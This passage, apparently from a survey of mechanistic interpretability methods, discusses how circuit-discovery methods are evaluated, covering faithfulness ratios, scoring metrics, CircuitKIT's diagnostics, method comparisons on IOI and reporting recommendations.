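Recent studies often report overlap and faithfulness together. In October 2026, Kisako and colleagues did so when they compared circuits for language and arithmetic across ten tasks and five models, with 500 prompt pairs per task. They also defined circuit size in three ways: the top 2.5% of edges, the top 5%, and the smallest circuit to reach 85% faithfulness. Language and arithmetic circuits remained broadly separate under all three definitions, which makes the finding more credible than a result at a single size.

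Their main figures divide each circuit's faithfulness on a task by that of the task's own circuit, and these ratios don't show how faithful either circuit is in absolute terms. They also published the raw scores. The table shows two examples from Llama-3.1-8B, with circuits containing 2.5% of the edges.

| Circuit | Tested on | Faithfulness | Faithfulness of the task's own circuit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
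| Spelling out an expression | Arithmetic | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Gendered pronouns | Subject–verb agreement | 0.94 | 1.60 | 0.59 |

The spelling circuit has the higher transfer ratio, but it recovers only 41% of the model's behaviour on arithmetic. Its ratio is high because the arithmetic circuit isn't very faithful either. The pronoun circuit recovers 94% of the behaviour on agreement, but its ratio is low because the agreement circuit overshoots. Kisako and colleagues warn that readers need the scores before division for this reason. They also average percentages over prompts, which Wu and colleagues advise against.

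The choice of metric affected one of the comparisons between language and arithmetic circuits. In one task, the model must name the part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first, and the main experiments scored only the first token of the answer, "2". In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for subject–verb agreement scored 0.31 on this task, nearly as high as the arithmetic circuit's 0.36. Most of the language circuits did worse when the researchers scored the whole answer, "2 * 5", so some of the apparent transfer came from scoring only the first token.

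Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, build several criteria into CircuitKIT, a software library they released in July 2026. It runs six diagnostics:

| Diagnostic | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Causal patching | Faithfulness when edges outside the circuit carry corrupted values |
| Ablation faithfulness | Faithfulness when components outside the circuit carry zeros or averages |
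| Stability | How similar the circuits are when the search uses new samples of prompts |
| Robustness | Whether the circuit's score survives paraphrases, distracting sentences and other corruptions |
| Baseline comparison | How far the circuit beats random circuits of the same size, and circuits chosen by weight size |
| Generalization | Whether the circuit works on a related task |

An optional seventh measures whether changes to the model based on the circuit have consistent effects when the researcher repeats the search.

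To validate the library, Seth and colleagues ran six discovery methods on IOI in GPT-2 small, giving each the same budget of nodes. Their results, unlike MIB's, let us compare faithfulness and overlap on the same model. Recall is the share of 15 heads from the published circuit that appear among a method's 15 highest-scoring nodes.

| Method | Causal patching | Ablation with zeros | Recall of published heads |
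|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.000 | 0.883 | 0.600 |
| EAP-IG | 1.000 | 0.698 | 0.600 |
| EAP-GP | 1.000 | 0.217 | 0.667 |
| ACDC | 0.208 | 0.039 | 0.133 |
| IBCircuit | 0.490 | 0.709 | 0.333 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.894 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

EAP-GP is a variant of EAP-IG that adapts its path between the clean and corrupted inputs to the model. IBCircuit learns which components to keep, using only clean prompts. EAP-GP finds the largest number of published heads and ties for first on patching, but ranks fifth of six when zeros are used instead of the corrupted values. Contextual decomposition ranks first when zeros are used, but finds none of the published heads. ACDC is last or nearly last on every measure, which Seth and colleagues attribute to forcing its edges into a fixed number of nodes.

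Contextual decomposition has been presented as finding a faithful circuit that differs from the published one, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Twelve of its top 15 nodes are MLPs, which the published circuit largely leaves unexplained. The faithfulness scores also apply to the whole circuit, while recall counts only the top 15 nodes, so some of the published heads could rank lower. When Hsu and colleagues ranked only heads in 2024, the same method agreed very well with the published circuits.

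Comparing a circuit with a random one of the same size can show when a high score means little. On IOI in Gemma-2-2B, EAP-IG's circuit had a perfect patching score but performed only 1.2 times as well as the random circuit. In Llama-3.2-1B, where the patching score was also perfect, it performed 7.2 times as well.

When diagnostics rank methods differently, running more of them doesn't settle which ranking to use. Scores can also vary between runs. Seth and colleagues include a separate run to show the software's output, and in it EAP-IG scored 0.33 for ablation on IOI in GPT-2 small, less than half the 0.70 in the table.

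### What a comparison should report

Readers need enough detail to tell whether one method finds better circuits or just suits the test better. The table lists the main details and why they matter.

| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| The ablation used in the search and in the test, with the source of the replacement values | A method may lead only because its search used the same ablation as the test |
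| The metric, how it averages over prompts, and whether scores above the model's count as better | CPR and CMD can favour opposite methods |
| Faithfulness at each circuit size, with random circuits of the same size | An integrated score can hide complete failure in small circuits |
| The spread across prompts and across repeated searches | A good average can hide prompts on which the circuit fails, and one search may not be typical |
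| What the researchers did to test completeness | A faithful circuit can leave out backup and harmful components |
| The source of any answer key, including who chose its edges and with which ablation | A method can score well by repeating the annotators' mistakes |

Completeness is the hardest of these to report as a number. Mueller and colleagues say no one can compute it in practice without knowing the true circuit, and their benchmark assesses it only through edge recovery on the constructed model. None of CircuitKIT's six diagnostics measures it. For a pretrained model, researchers can list the sets of components they knocked out in both the circuit and the model, and report the largest difference they found between the two.
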